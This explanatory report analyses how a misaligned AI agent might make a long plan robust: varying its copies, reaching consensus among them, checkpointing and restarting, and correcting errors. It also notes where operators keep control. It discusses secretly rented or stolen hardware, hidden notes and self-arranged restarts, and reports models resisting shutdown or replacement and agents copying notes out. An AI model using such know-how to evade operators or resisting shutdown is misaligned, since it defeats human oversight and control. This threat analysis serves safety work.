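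They then ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and a defender trained against them. This training made attacks harder, but the last attacker won 42% of games against the last defender. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender searched a moderate amount and only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much.

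Finally, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type behind most language models, and trained it from scratch. Training took the equivalent of 563 days on a single graphics processor. The new program was weaker than the old type for the same amount of computation. It lost 78% of its games to an adversary adapted to it, so the type of network was evidently not the cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, in which a program plays only against itself and may never learn to handle positions that neither side tends to create.

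Later work has improved on this but has not settled the matter. *ResTNet* (2024) combined the two types of network and substantially reduced the original adversary's success rate, which had averaged 70%. In 2026, KataGo's developers released transformer networks. The game-analysis service AI Sensei says in its announcement, *Transformers are here*, that these networks play more strongly and misread complicated fights less often, but that claim is about ordinary games. No one appears to have published a test of them against a newly trained adversary. KataGo's creator says in a Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, that Go programs still struggle with circular groups, among other things.

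A human victory over the Go program KataGo in July 2026 is weaker evidence of brittleness than it may seem. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one. But he started each game with a two-stone advantage. He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). In the second game, he tried to protect his early lead by reducing the open space on the board, an ordinary strategy for a player who is ahead.

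High skill does not by itself remove brittleness, and common repairs can leave much of it in place. But that brittleness offers limited comfort to someone who wants a misaligned agent to fail. KataGo plays superbly until an opponent steers it into a ring, and finding this weakness took a program that could query KataGo's network and play against it repeatedly. Without such an opponent, the blind spot might rarely matter. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little effort compared with finding it, so an attack that defenders have used once may not work for long on a system that can retrain. Developers have one advantage over most attackers, since they hold the weights of their own models and can search for weaknesses before they need them.

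### Could a capable system make its copies different?

An agent that understood this might deliberately vary its copies. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for failures that could affect all the parts, then change the design to prevent them, rather than leaving diversity to chance. Similar methods are becoming available for AI models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares models by measuring patterns in their outputs, without access to their weights. Among 38 models, groups selected for diversity this way gave the same wrong answer less often than equally capable groups, and were right more often when they voted. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) develops a theory of how to train a group of models so that they seldom all fail the same person, rather than only making each one accurate.

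An agent can now write diverse versions of a program cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that writing *N* versions used to cost about *N* times as much as writing one, but that language models have greatly reduced the cost of each. An agent could write five versions of an important script in an afternoon. Varying the agent's own judgement is harder. Nogueira and colleagues found that different prompts and languages make little difference. The agent would therefore need different models.

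Other models may be less capable, which limits their value in a vote. If an agent is right 90% of the time and its two partners are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right only 87% of the time, even if all their errors are independent. The agent would do better to ignore its partners. The vote beats the agent alone only if each partner is right more than 75% of the time. Leading models from different companies could well be that accurate on many tasks, but an agent limited to models it could run secretly on stolen or rented hardware might not find good enough partners.

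A different model probably has different goals, which is a bigger problem for a misaligned agent. Copying its own weights preserves the unintended goal along with the blind spots. Bringing in another company's model might remove some of the blind spots, but that model could refuse to help or report the plan. The agent could fine-tune a copy of itself instead, but this risks changing the goal, and the copy would still share most of its training history with the original. Training a new model from scratch would take far more computing power than the Go experiment did, and the new network in that experiment still had the old weakness.

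The agent could catch many of its technical errors by giving another model small, innocent-looking jobs, such as checking a calculation or reviewing a script, without revealing what they were for. This would help less against a mistaken view of the whole situation, because the agent would build that view into the questions it asked. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* identifies the same limit in software testing, where any number of models may check a program against a specification that none of them can question.

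An agent would also have trouble finding out how independent its copies were. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability required of, for instance, flight-control software. Failures at that level are so rare that testers would have to wait too long to see enough of them. This would matter to an agent that needed to be almost certain of success, but one content with a 95% chance could learn most of what it needed from a few hundred trial tasks, if it could run them unnoticed.

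Redundancy therefore reduces some forms of fragility much more than others. Even identical copies on separate machines protect well against a failed disk or a crashed process. They do little against an unfamiliar situation that the model misreads every time, and the available remedies either require trusted partners or leave much of the shared fault in place. A misaligned agent's best chance of removing such a fault may be to wait for its developers to fix it, since they have their own reasons to make the next model less brittle. In the meantime, adding copies gives operators more to notice, and the more the copies differ, the more often they will disagree about what to do.

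## Keeping copies in agreement

Copies working on the same plan have to agree on which of them acts and on what they have already done. Suppose an agent runs two copies on separate machines and needs to make one payment to rent a server. Each copy might leave the payment to the other, so that neither pays, or both might pay, which wastes money and may attract attention. Both failures can happen without either copy crashing, and adding a third copy would make agreement harder.

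### Electing a leader

The usual solution is for one copy, the leader, to give all the orders while the others record them and stand ready to replace it. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, a widely used method for ordinary servers. The leader regularly sends the other servers a short message called a heartbeat, and each server restarts a timer whenever one arrives. A server whose timer runs out treats the leader as failed and asks the others for votes. To win, it needs votes from a majority of the whole group, with crashed servers counted in the total. Each server votes only once per election, so two candidates can't both win.

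If all the timers ran out together, every server would vote for itself and no server would win. Raft therefore gives each timer a random length, typically between 150 and 300 milliseconds. When Ongaro and Ousterhout repeatedly crashed the leader of a five-server group, elections without this randomness consistently took more than ten seconds. Varying the timers by five milliseconds cut the median time without a leader to 287 milliseconds.

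Failover, the handing of work from a failed part to a standby, relies on a guess, because a standby that stops receiving messages from the leader cannot determine whether the leader has crashed, slowed down or lost its connection. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, a system with one leader and one standby can end up with two leaders this way. If the link between the two machines breaks but both can still reach everything else, the standby takes over while the old leader keeps working. One of them might then order the agent's files moved to a new server just as the other cancels that server's rental.

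Majority voting prevents much of this. If a network fault separates five servers into groups of two and three, only the group of three can elect a leader. An old leader in the smaller group can still issue orders, but Raft treats an order as final only once a majority of all five servers has stored it. Raft also numbers each leader's term, and the old leader steps down when it receives a message with a higher term number.

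A bank does not check Raft's term numbers, though, so an old leader could still send it a payment. One remedy is a lease, which Lampson's *How to Build a Highly Available System Using Consensus* describes as a lock that times out. The leader may act only until its lease expires, and the other servers wait at least that long before replacing it. This works only if their clocks run at nearly the same speed.

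### Three limits on agreement

Agreement can be impossible to guarantee even when every message arrives and nobody lies. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, consider a group of running programs, or processes, that must choose between 0 and 1. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but may take any amount of time to do so. Processes may also run at any speed. They have no synchronised clocks and cannot detect that another process has stopped. Under these conditions, if even one process may stop, no deterministic procedure can guarantee both that the processes never choose different values and that they eventually choose one. (They rule out the trivial procedure of always choosing 0.)

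The proof shows that the outcome can start undecided and that an unlucky order of messages can keep it undecided forever. If the outcome depended on which of two steps one process took next, the other processes would still have to be able to decide without it, since it might have stopped. But they could not know which step it had taken, so their decision might contradict the outcome set by that step.

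The theorem does not show how often this happens. Fischer and colleagues say such problems may still have practical solutions under more realistic assumptions about timing or a weaker requirement, such as reaching a decision with probability 1.

When a network splits, a group also has to choose between consistency and availability. *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2002) defines these terms for data that several machines share. The data are consistent if every read and write appears to happen at a single instant, as if there were only one machine. They are available if every request that reaches a working machine eventually gets a response. No system can guarantee both if the network may lose any number of messages.

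To see why, we can imagine the machines split into two groups, with every message between them lost. Someone writes a new value to the first group, which has to accept it to remain available. Someone else then reads the value from the second group, which also has to respond but has only the old value. Giving each machine a clock doesn't remove the contradiction, but it lets machines detect missing messages, so they can limit outdated answers to times when messages are being lost.

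Both of these results assume that a process follows its instructions for as long as it runs. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) drops that assumption. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, but some of these generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may do anything. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be his. Every message arrives correctly, the receiver knows who sent it, and generals can detect a missing message, but a traitor can lie about what someone else told him. Under these conditions, tolerating *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals, so four for one traitor and seven for two.

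Three generals cannot guarantee agreement if even one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant says the commander told him to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell which of them is lying. He must attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must retreat if the commander told him to, so a disloyal commander can make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat. With a fourth general, each lieutenant can compare three reports and follow the majority.

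Signatures that nobody can forge remove this limit, because a traitor can no longer misreport an order. Lamport and colleagues show that loyal generals can then agree no matter how many traitors there are. Copies of an AI agent could use ordinary digital signatures for this. But signatures don't ensure that the order is a good one, and if the generals vote on a plan, traitors can still tip a close vote.

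### How Paxos and Raft cope

Paxos, an older method that Lamport (2001) explains in *Paxos Made Simple*, prevents contradictory decisions without relying on timing. A would-be leader picks a number and asks the other servers to promise to reject proposals with lower numbers. Each server that promises also reports the highest-numbered proposal it has accepted, if any. If a majority promise, the leader must propose the value from the highest-numbered proposal reported, or any value if none was reported. Any two majorities share at least one member, so a later leader always learns of an earlier decision and has to repeat it.

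Two servers can therefore both act as leader without the group choosing two different commands for the same place in the sequence. They may, however, keep overriding each other's attempts with higher numbers, so that the group chooses no command at all. Timeouts or random delays usually end this cycle, but the 1985 theorem rules out a guarantee that they will.

When the network splits, Paxos and Raft keep the data consistent by making the servers in the minority wait. Neither method tolerates servers that send false messages. A system needs five servers to keep working when two stop, and seven when two behave arbitrarily and messages aren't signed.

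Raft works smoothly only if its timeouts are much longer than messages take to arrive and much shorter than the typical time between a server's crashes. An AI agent may take minutes over a single step, so a small separate program would have to send its heartbeats. These would show that the machine was running, but not that the agent was making progress. The copies could also wait longer before replacing a leader. If the leader crashed once a day and the others waited ten minutes each time, they would lose about 0.7% of their working time. That might be unacceptable for a bank's website, but it would hardly matter to a month-long plan.

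### When the participants are AI agents

Raft assumes that servers that carry out the same commands in the same order end up in the same state. But two copies of a language model may interpret the same instruction differently, so they would do better to record specific decisions, such as which invoice to pay and from which account.

Small models are bad at reaching agreement through conversation. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on one of the numbers they had started with. There were no traitors, and no agent had a reason to prefer any particular number, but the groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Most failures were stalemates. The larger of the two models succeeded 67.4% of the time and the smaller 15.8%. Mentioning that there might be traitors, even though there were none, lowered the larger model's success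 rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

A simple software filter can fix much of this. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, gave a similar task to 15 copies of an even smaller model, sometimes with hostile agents added. Their filter discarded the six highest and six lowest proposals before each agent chose its next number. With the filter, the copies agreed in all ten trials at each setting, whether there were zero, two or four hostile agents. Without it, they agreed in six, three and two trials respectively. The hostile agents pushed towards extreme numbers and had no information about the filter, so subtler attacks might have prevented agreement more often.

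Stronger models also interfere with one another. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave programming projects to teams of up to five agents, all running on the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the teams worked at a median of 1.36 times the speed of a single agent. Teams that divided the work themselves were slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed. Their agents overwrote one another's files and started tasks before the ones they depended on were complete, and the median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

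Those teams did have the advantage that faster agents could pick up a slow teammate's work. A shared record of tasks can preserve some of that flexibility with less confusion. In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), agents that kept such a record sent 20.4 messages per task, compared with 34.8 in teams without a leader. Agents in the July 2026 OpenAI incident improvised their own rules for holding and taking over work.

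### Whether copies would want the same thing

Shared weights help copies agree from the start. If their goal is for a certain company to fail, they all aim for the same outcome, and it doesn't matter which copy causes it. They can also predict one another well enough to need fewer messages. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that models with more similar internal representations cooperate more.

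But copies with identical weights can have conflicting goals. If each copy wants to keep its own run going, and there is only enough computing power for one, they are rivals. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some philosophers argue that you should cooperate with an exact copy of yourself, because your choice is strong evidence of what the copy will choose. Others reply that your choice doesn't cause the copy's, so you should still defect.

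Existing models also differ on this. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their partner was. Six went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but not at all at 100%.

Kundu and colleagues also calculate a limit on how much near-copies could lose by failing to cooperate. Let *b* be the chance that another agent would change its strategy along with you, *n* the number of agents, and *R* the difference between an agent's best and worst possible payoffs. In a stable arrangement where everyone follows the same strategy, each agent falls short of the best such arrangement by at most *R*(1 − *b*^(*n* − 1)). If *b* is 0.95, that limit is 5% of *R* for two agents but 37% for ten. Large groups may lose much less than this, but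 the guarantee is weaker. Exact copies are rare in practice because they need the same prompt and surrounding software as well as the same model.

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, put newer models in a simulation where they had to earn credits to avoid being shut down. GPT-5.6-Sol would often accept shutdown to give 10,000 extra credits to a partner described as its "continuation". It almost never did so for a "fork", even though the descriptions were otherwise identical. Claude Fable 5.1 made such sacrifices for nearly any partner, including models with different weights. Perrault and Wilder caution that small changes in framing can alter these results dramatically, and that the models could probably detect that the environment was a test. Still, the results do not support the idea that shared weights alone determine whom a model will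 help.

Copies may also come to disagree. One that discovers its operators are suspicious might want to stop while the others want to continue. Sharing what it has learned could settle that disagreement, because they still have the same goal. Disagreements caused by later training are harder to resolve. If developers retrain the copies they control, an escaped copy with the old weights may find that its former partners now want to report it. Even a newer model with equally bad goals might not be an ally. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation rates among 25 models in the same repeated prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, and differed between companies and between model generations.

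A copy that turns against the plan is in effect a Byzantine fault. A group of seven could tolerate two such copies, but only if the other five kept to the plan. If a common cause, such as a malicious web page, diverted all seven, no voting rule would help.

### Delay or defeat

The limits proved by the three theorems would slow a capable group of copies more than they would stop it. The group might sometimes have to wait for a leader, leave a cut-off minority idle, or use extra copies or signatures. It would not have to invent the methods either. Ongaro and Ousterhout had already counted about 25 independent open-source versions of Raft by 2014.

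How much the delay matters depends on the plan. Copies searching different computer systems for security flaws can work almost independently, and if two search the same system, they only waste some effort. Copies need to agree before taking actions that they cannot safely repeat or undo, such as making a payment or deleting a file that has no backup. Operators could delay those actions by cutting the links between copies, or cause mistakes if the copies went ahead anyway.

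Conflicting goals are a more serious obstacle and could end a joint plan altogether, because an agreement method cannot ensure that copies follow it. But copies that stop cooperating may still each do harm, and a plan that one copy can carry out alone does not require agreement.

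## Checkpointing and restart, usually supplied by developers

A single copy can also recover from its own crashes if it can resume its work from a checkpoint, a state saved before the crash. Checkpoints save a little time on short jobs, but a long job on an unreliable machine may never finish without them.

### What it costs to start again

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, its machine crashes at random once every 10 hours on average, and every crash sends the job back to the beginning. Because crashes are random, the hazard rate (the chance of failure per hour, given that none has happened yet) stays constant. Call this rate λ, here 0.1, and the length of the job *T*. The chance of getting through *T* hours without a crash is e^(−λ*T*), or about 1 in 22,000, so the job needs about 22,000 attempts on average. Nearly all of them end in a crash, after about 10 hours on average. The expected total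 time is (e^(λ*T*) − 1)/λ, which is about 220,000 hours, or 25 years.

Now suppose the job saves its progress after every hour of work, and each save takes 3 minutes. A crash then costs only the work since the last save. Each hour of work, with its save, is a small job of 1.05 hours, and the formula gives an average of 1.107 hours for it. A hundred of these take about 111 hours. (This treats restarts as instant. If each took ten minutes, the total would rise by about two hours.)

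Doubling the length of the job multiplies the average time by about 22,000 without checkpoints, but only doubles it with them. It is therefore wrong to expect a long plan to fail from the accumulated risk of crashes if the agent can save its work. Unnoticed mistakes may still accumulate and make the plan fail, since the agent saves them along with everything else.

### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely loses work when the system crashes. Let *C* be the time each save takes, *M* the average time between failures and *t* the time between saves. Saving takes up a share *C*/*t* of the time, and repeating lost work takes up about *t*/(2*M*), because a crash comes on average halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when these shares are equal, so the best *t* is the square root of 2*CM*. Young published this formula in 1974, and *Optimal Checkpoint Interval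 with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a simplified derivation. In the example, *C* is 0.05 hours and *M* is 10 hours, so the best interval is one hour.

Daly later refined the formula to include the restart time *R*. *Checkpointing to minimize completion time for Inter-dependent Parallel Processes on Volunteer Grids* (2016) gives one version as √(2*C*(*M* + *R*)) − *C*. With ten-minute restarts, this version shortens the interval from 60 minutes to about 57. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) points out that both formulas are approximations that work only if saving and restarting take little time compared with the time between failures.

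The exact interval doesn't matter much:

| Time between saves | Average time to finish 100 hours of work |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 122 hours |
| 1 hour | 111 hours |
| 4 hours | 125 hours |
| 10 hours | 173 hours |
| 25 hours | 450 hours |
| No saves | 220,000 hours |

The machine doesn't have to be reliable either. If it crashed every hour on average and the job saved every 19 minutes, the work would still take only about 140 hours.

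### Training runs that fail every few hours

Training a large AI model keeps thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, working in step for weeks, so a fault in one can stop them all. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs at Meta. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unexpected ones. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and people had to intervene significantly only three times because automation handled the other interruptions.

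Newer systems lose less time. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs that spent 97% of its time on productive training. Their system can save after every training step with less than 0.9% overhead. It keeps spare machines ready and stores each machine group's backup where a fault that stops the group is unlikely to destroy the backup too.

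Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that a job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta spent 95–97% of its time training, but they found that ordinary restarts stop working well at 100,000 GPUs. They estimate a failure every 18 minutes at that scale. Restarting everything took up to 10 of those minutes, which left only 44% of the time for training. They raised this to 80% by restarting only the group of GPUs that contained the fault while the others kept running.

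Smaller runs can also lose a lot of time. Reflection AI trained its Beam model on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that 77.0% of that time was useful and that a typical restart lost roughly an hour. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a run on 504 GPUs that failed every 56.2 hours on average. Across 23 abnormal stops, it lost a mean of 0.98 hours of work per stop. Saves in one stage of that run were 2.2 hours apart, so by Young's reasoning the average loss would be 1.1 hours.

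An agent would have far fewer hardware failures than these runs because it needs far fewer machines. Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or one every 435 days for a single server. An agent whose model needed ten such servers could expect an interruption about every six weeks, and its own software would probably crash sooner.

### What an agent has to save

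An AI agent's state includes the model's weights, the text it is working with, its notes and files, and the credentials that give it access to other systems.

The weights are by far the largest part of what an agent needs to restart. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes at one byte each. But the weights normally stay the same while an agent works, so one good copy is enough for any number of restarts.

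The context is the text the model can use at a given moment, including its instructions and the results of its recent actions. It changes at every step but is tiny by comparison. Beam can take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, which is a few megabytes of text. A crash wipes out the model's internal calculations about that text, but the model can redo them by rereading the text. It might then choose a different next step, though it would have the same information.

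Notes and files matter even if nothing crashes, because a long task can outgrow the model's context. A common remedy is compaction, in which the model replaces earlier text with a summary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that choosing what to keep can cause failures, because it is hard to predict which details later steps will need. Anthropic therefore keeps a full log outside the context, so an agent can look up earlier events.

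Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, are easy to store, but the organisation that issued them can cancel them. An agent also needs to know what it has already done in the outside world. If it crashes just after making a payment but before recording it, it can't tell from its log whether the payment went through. The restarted agent has to check the account before trying again, or it risks paying twice.

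### Why developers supply recovery anyway

Anthropic originally ran all the parts of an agent in one container, an isolated software environment. If the container failed, the session was lost, and if it stopped responding, engineers had to try to revive it. The company then split the agent into a log of events, a sandbox where the model runs code and edits files, and a harness, the program that calls the model and passes on its requests. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and continues from the last recorded event. If the sandbox fails, the model gets an error message and can ask for a new sandbox.

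Anthropic did this to sell a service for long-running agents. Its product post *The evolution of agentic surfaces* lists this among the problems with the common older design: "when the container dies, the run dies with it". The service's recovery does not depend on the agent having a goal of surviving. A misaligned agent using the service would get the same recovery as any other agent, so it would not have to draw attention to itself by arranging its own.

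Simple recovery doesn't require a large company. Osmani says in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a file that records its progress. In his view, most of what Google and Anthropic have added makes this pattern recoverable, secure and observable at scale.

Developers also work around weaknesses that later models don't have. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic added context resets to the harness. When the company used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone and the resets were unnecessary.

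### Agents that worked for days

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* described long-term autonomous operation as not yet feasible. By September, dozens of agents had worked largely autonomously for 11 days on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

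Martin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. A shared record of how each statement depended on smaller ones solved the problem. Any agent could search it for unproved statements that were ready to work on. A researcher also gave the agents some direction.

In a second experiment, Martin and colleagues had 1,000 agents reproduce the proof in 28.7 hours without that platform or a researcher directing the work, although the team supplied 47 results from the first proof. The agents used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work, and they submitted their proofs to a shared repository. If one agent failed, the project would therefore mostly lose only the work that agent had not submitted. When the team had earlier run 100 agents on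 one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out, so they gave each agent its own virtual machine.

Other mathematical projects ran for similar lengths of time. *FormaTheoria* (2026) presents a system that turns published mathematics into computer-checked proofs and protects approved results in a permanent library. Han Yangmei reported in *China Science Daily* (2026) that its longest run lasted 9.17 days and involved hundreds of context compressions. The system also records failed approaches so that it doesn't repeat them. In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a computer-checked proof of 43.1 million lines. Dozens of agents produced it over 24 days, directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians.

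Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a proof checker can verify each saved result before anyone builds on it. An agent carrying out a fraud would have no such checker and would also have to hide its records. Still, a model's limited context no longer prevents agents from working for days.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

Some developers also keep models long after they stop offering them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason was safety, since some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic also noted that some users value particular models, that researchers want to study old ones, and that the models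 might have interests that matter morally. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Preservation makes retirement less final, and so may give a model less reason to resist it. This fits the Palisade experiments, in which models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again. But preservation also keeps a misaligned model's weights in storage, along with any unintended goals they contain. A thief could run them again, or management could later decide to.

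Stored weights can't do anything by themselves, though. Anthropic retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them rise roughly in proportion to their number. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but the company decides whether and when.

### Where checkpoints fall short

A checkpoint can save a corrupted state. Faulty hardware sometimes returns a wrong number without reporting an error, and in training that number can spread into the weights. Wang (2026), in *SCOUT*, notes that a checkpoint file can then contain exactly what the system wrote and still hold wrong values. Restoring the newest checkpoint may bring the corruption back, while going back much further throws away good work. Large training runs already contain several groups of processors doing equivalent work, so Wang's system has them repeat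 the same calculation and treats any result that differs from the majority as suspect. It certifies a checkpoint only after these comparisons find no suspect results.

Such faults can be hard to trace. Salpekar and colleagues linked 37 interruptions from numerical problems to seven machines, after investigations that took several hours to several days. In one case, the damage was in 32 consecutive parameters out of two trillion.

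Late detection also makes it harder to decide how often to save. Saxena and colleagues conclude that if errors take very long to detect, the best interval between saves is at least as long as the detection delay. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds instead that the delay leaves Young's interval unchanged. The results probably differ because the models assume the system keeps different numbers of old saves. A system that keeps only the newest save may have no error-free save to return to, while one that keeps many can return to an older one.

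For an agent, the equivalent of a corrupted checkpoint is a false note, such as a record that a program passed tests the agent never ran. The restarted agent may treat that note as fact. Operators who restart an agent to get rid of bad behaviour face the same problem. If a malicious web page has given the agent a new goal, restarting with an empty context would remove that goal, but resuming from the full log would bring it back. Neither kind of restart removes a goal that is in the weights.

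Restarting also fails when the same fault returns every time. The formula for the average time assumes that crashes are random, but a bug may stop a program at the same step after every restart. For such cases, Wan and colleagues designed their system to return to an earlier version of the code as well as an earlier state of the model.

Something outside a stopped program also has to start it again. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) describes a run that froze without an error message and held 16 GPUs for about three hours before it triggered a watchdog, a program that checks for progress. The run lost about five more hours of work because it saved only at the end of each pass through the data. Staff training the Spanish language model Salamandra had to resubmit the job by hand after every error, although *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that standard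 scheduling software can queue the next job automatically. An agent that controls a computer could set up an automatic restart using tools included in most operating systems, but the computer has to be on, and its administrator can remove the instruction.

Control over storage is probably the most useful of these limits for safety. In its service, Anthropic holds the weights and the log, and keeps credentials in a vault that the agent never handles. The company can refuse to restart a session even if the agent has saved everything. An agent might copy its notes somewhere else, as some did in the July 2026 OpenAI incident, but those notes are useful only if a model can read and act on them.

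This control is much weaker for models whose weights anyone can download, as with Beam. If an operator deletes one copy of the weights, the agent's successor can use another, and a few megabytes of notes are easy to hide. The operator would have to cut off the successor's access to computers and accounts instead.

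## Detecting and repairing errors on long tasks

A restarted agent picks up its old mistakes along with its saved work, so the success of a long plan also depends on how many errors the agent makes and how many it corrects. In the earlier example, where one uncorrected error ruins the plan, an agent that gets 0.1% of its steps wrong and corrects none of them completes a 1,000-step plan 37% of the time and a 10,000-step plan about once in 22,000 attempts.

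In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied this argument to language models, which write their answers one token at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. That probability shrinks exponentially as answers get longer, and LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

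An agent can notice and repair its errors during a long task, much as someone solving a long equation can see that the two sides no longer match and go back to find the slip. The formula doesn't account for this, because it treats errors as independent of one another and impossible to undo.

### What repair changes

Suppose the agent checks every step, catches 99% of its errors and redoes those steps correctly. Only one step in 100,000 now leaves an error behind, so a plan of 10,000 steps succeeds 90% of the time. If the agent catches a share *c* of its errors, the chance of success is (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*n*. With an error rate of 0.1%, this gives:

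| Share of errors caught | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% |

Redoing the faulty steps takes almost no time, because 10,000 steps contain only about ten errors. The checks take longer. If each check takes a fifth as long as the step, the plan takes 20% longer. If the checker also rejects 5% of the good steps, the agent has to redo those too, but the added time is still small. Without any checks, the agent would have to reduce its errors to about one in 95,000 steps to have a 90% chance of completing the plan without an error.

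People who run large computer services also weigh making failures rarer against recovering from them faster. They measure availability, the share of time a system works, as MTTF/(MTTF + MTTR), where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR is the mean time to repair. A system that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes ten hours to repair is available 99% of the time, as is one that runs for one hour between failures and takes 36 seconds to repair.

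The time to repair a silent failure includes the time before anyone notices it. Suppose an agent makes a serious error after every ten hours of work on average and needs six minutes to fix it. If it notices immediately, 99% of its time is useful. If it notices ten hours later and has to throw away the work it did in the meantime, only about half its time is useful.

### Whether agents fail at a steady rate

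Much of the evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task on which METR would expect the agent to succeed half the time. Task length here means the time a human expert needs, so a time horizon measures difficulty rather than how long an agent can keep running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

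Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard rate fitted METR's early results reasonably well. On this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take, so its success rate has a half-life. If it has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task, it has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. It can reach 80% reliability only on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time, and 99% only on tasks about a seventieth as long.

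Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, where failing any one can fail the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. A constant hazard rate would give them a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may be better than agents at correcting their errors, but the result could also come from combining people of different ability, since the weaker ones fail early and the stronger ones keep the average up on long tasks.

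Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. The hazard rate is constant if the curve's shape parameter *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is less than 1, and rises if *k* is more than 1. The estimates of *k* were mostly around 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. On a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, the chance of success would be 0.1% with a constant hazard rate, 6% with a *k* of 0.6, and 20% with a *k* of 0.37.

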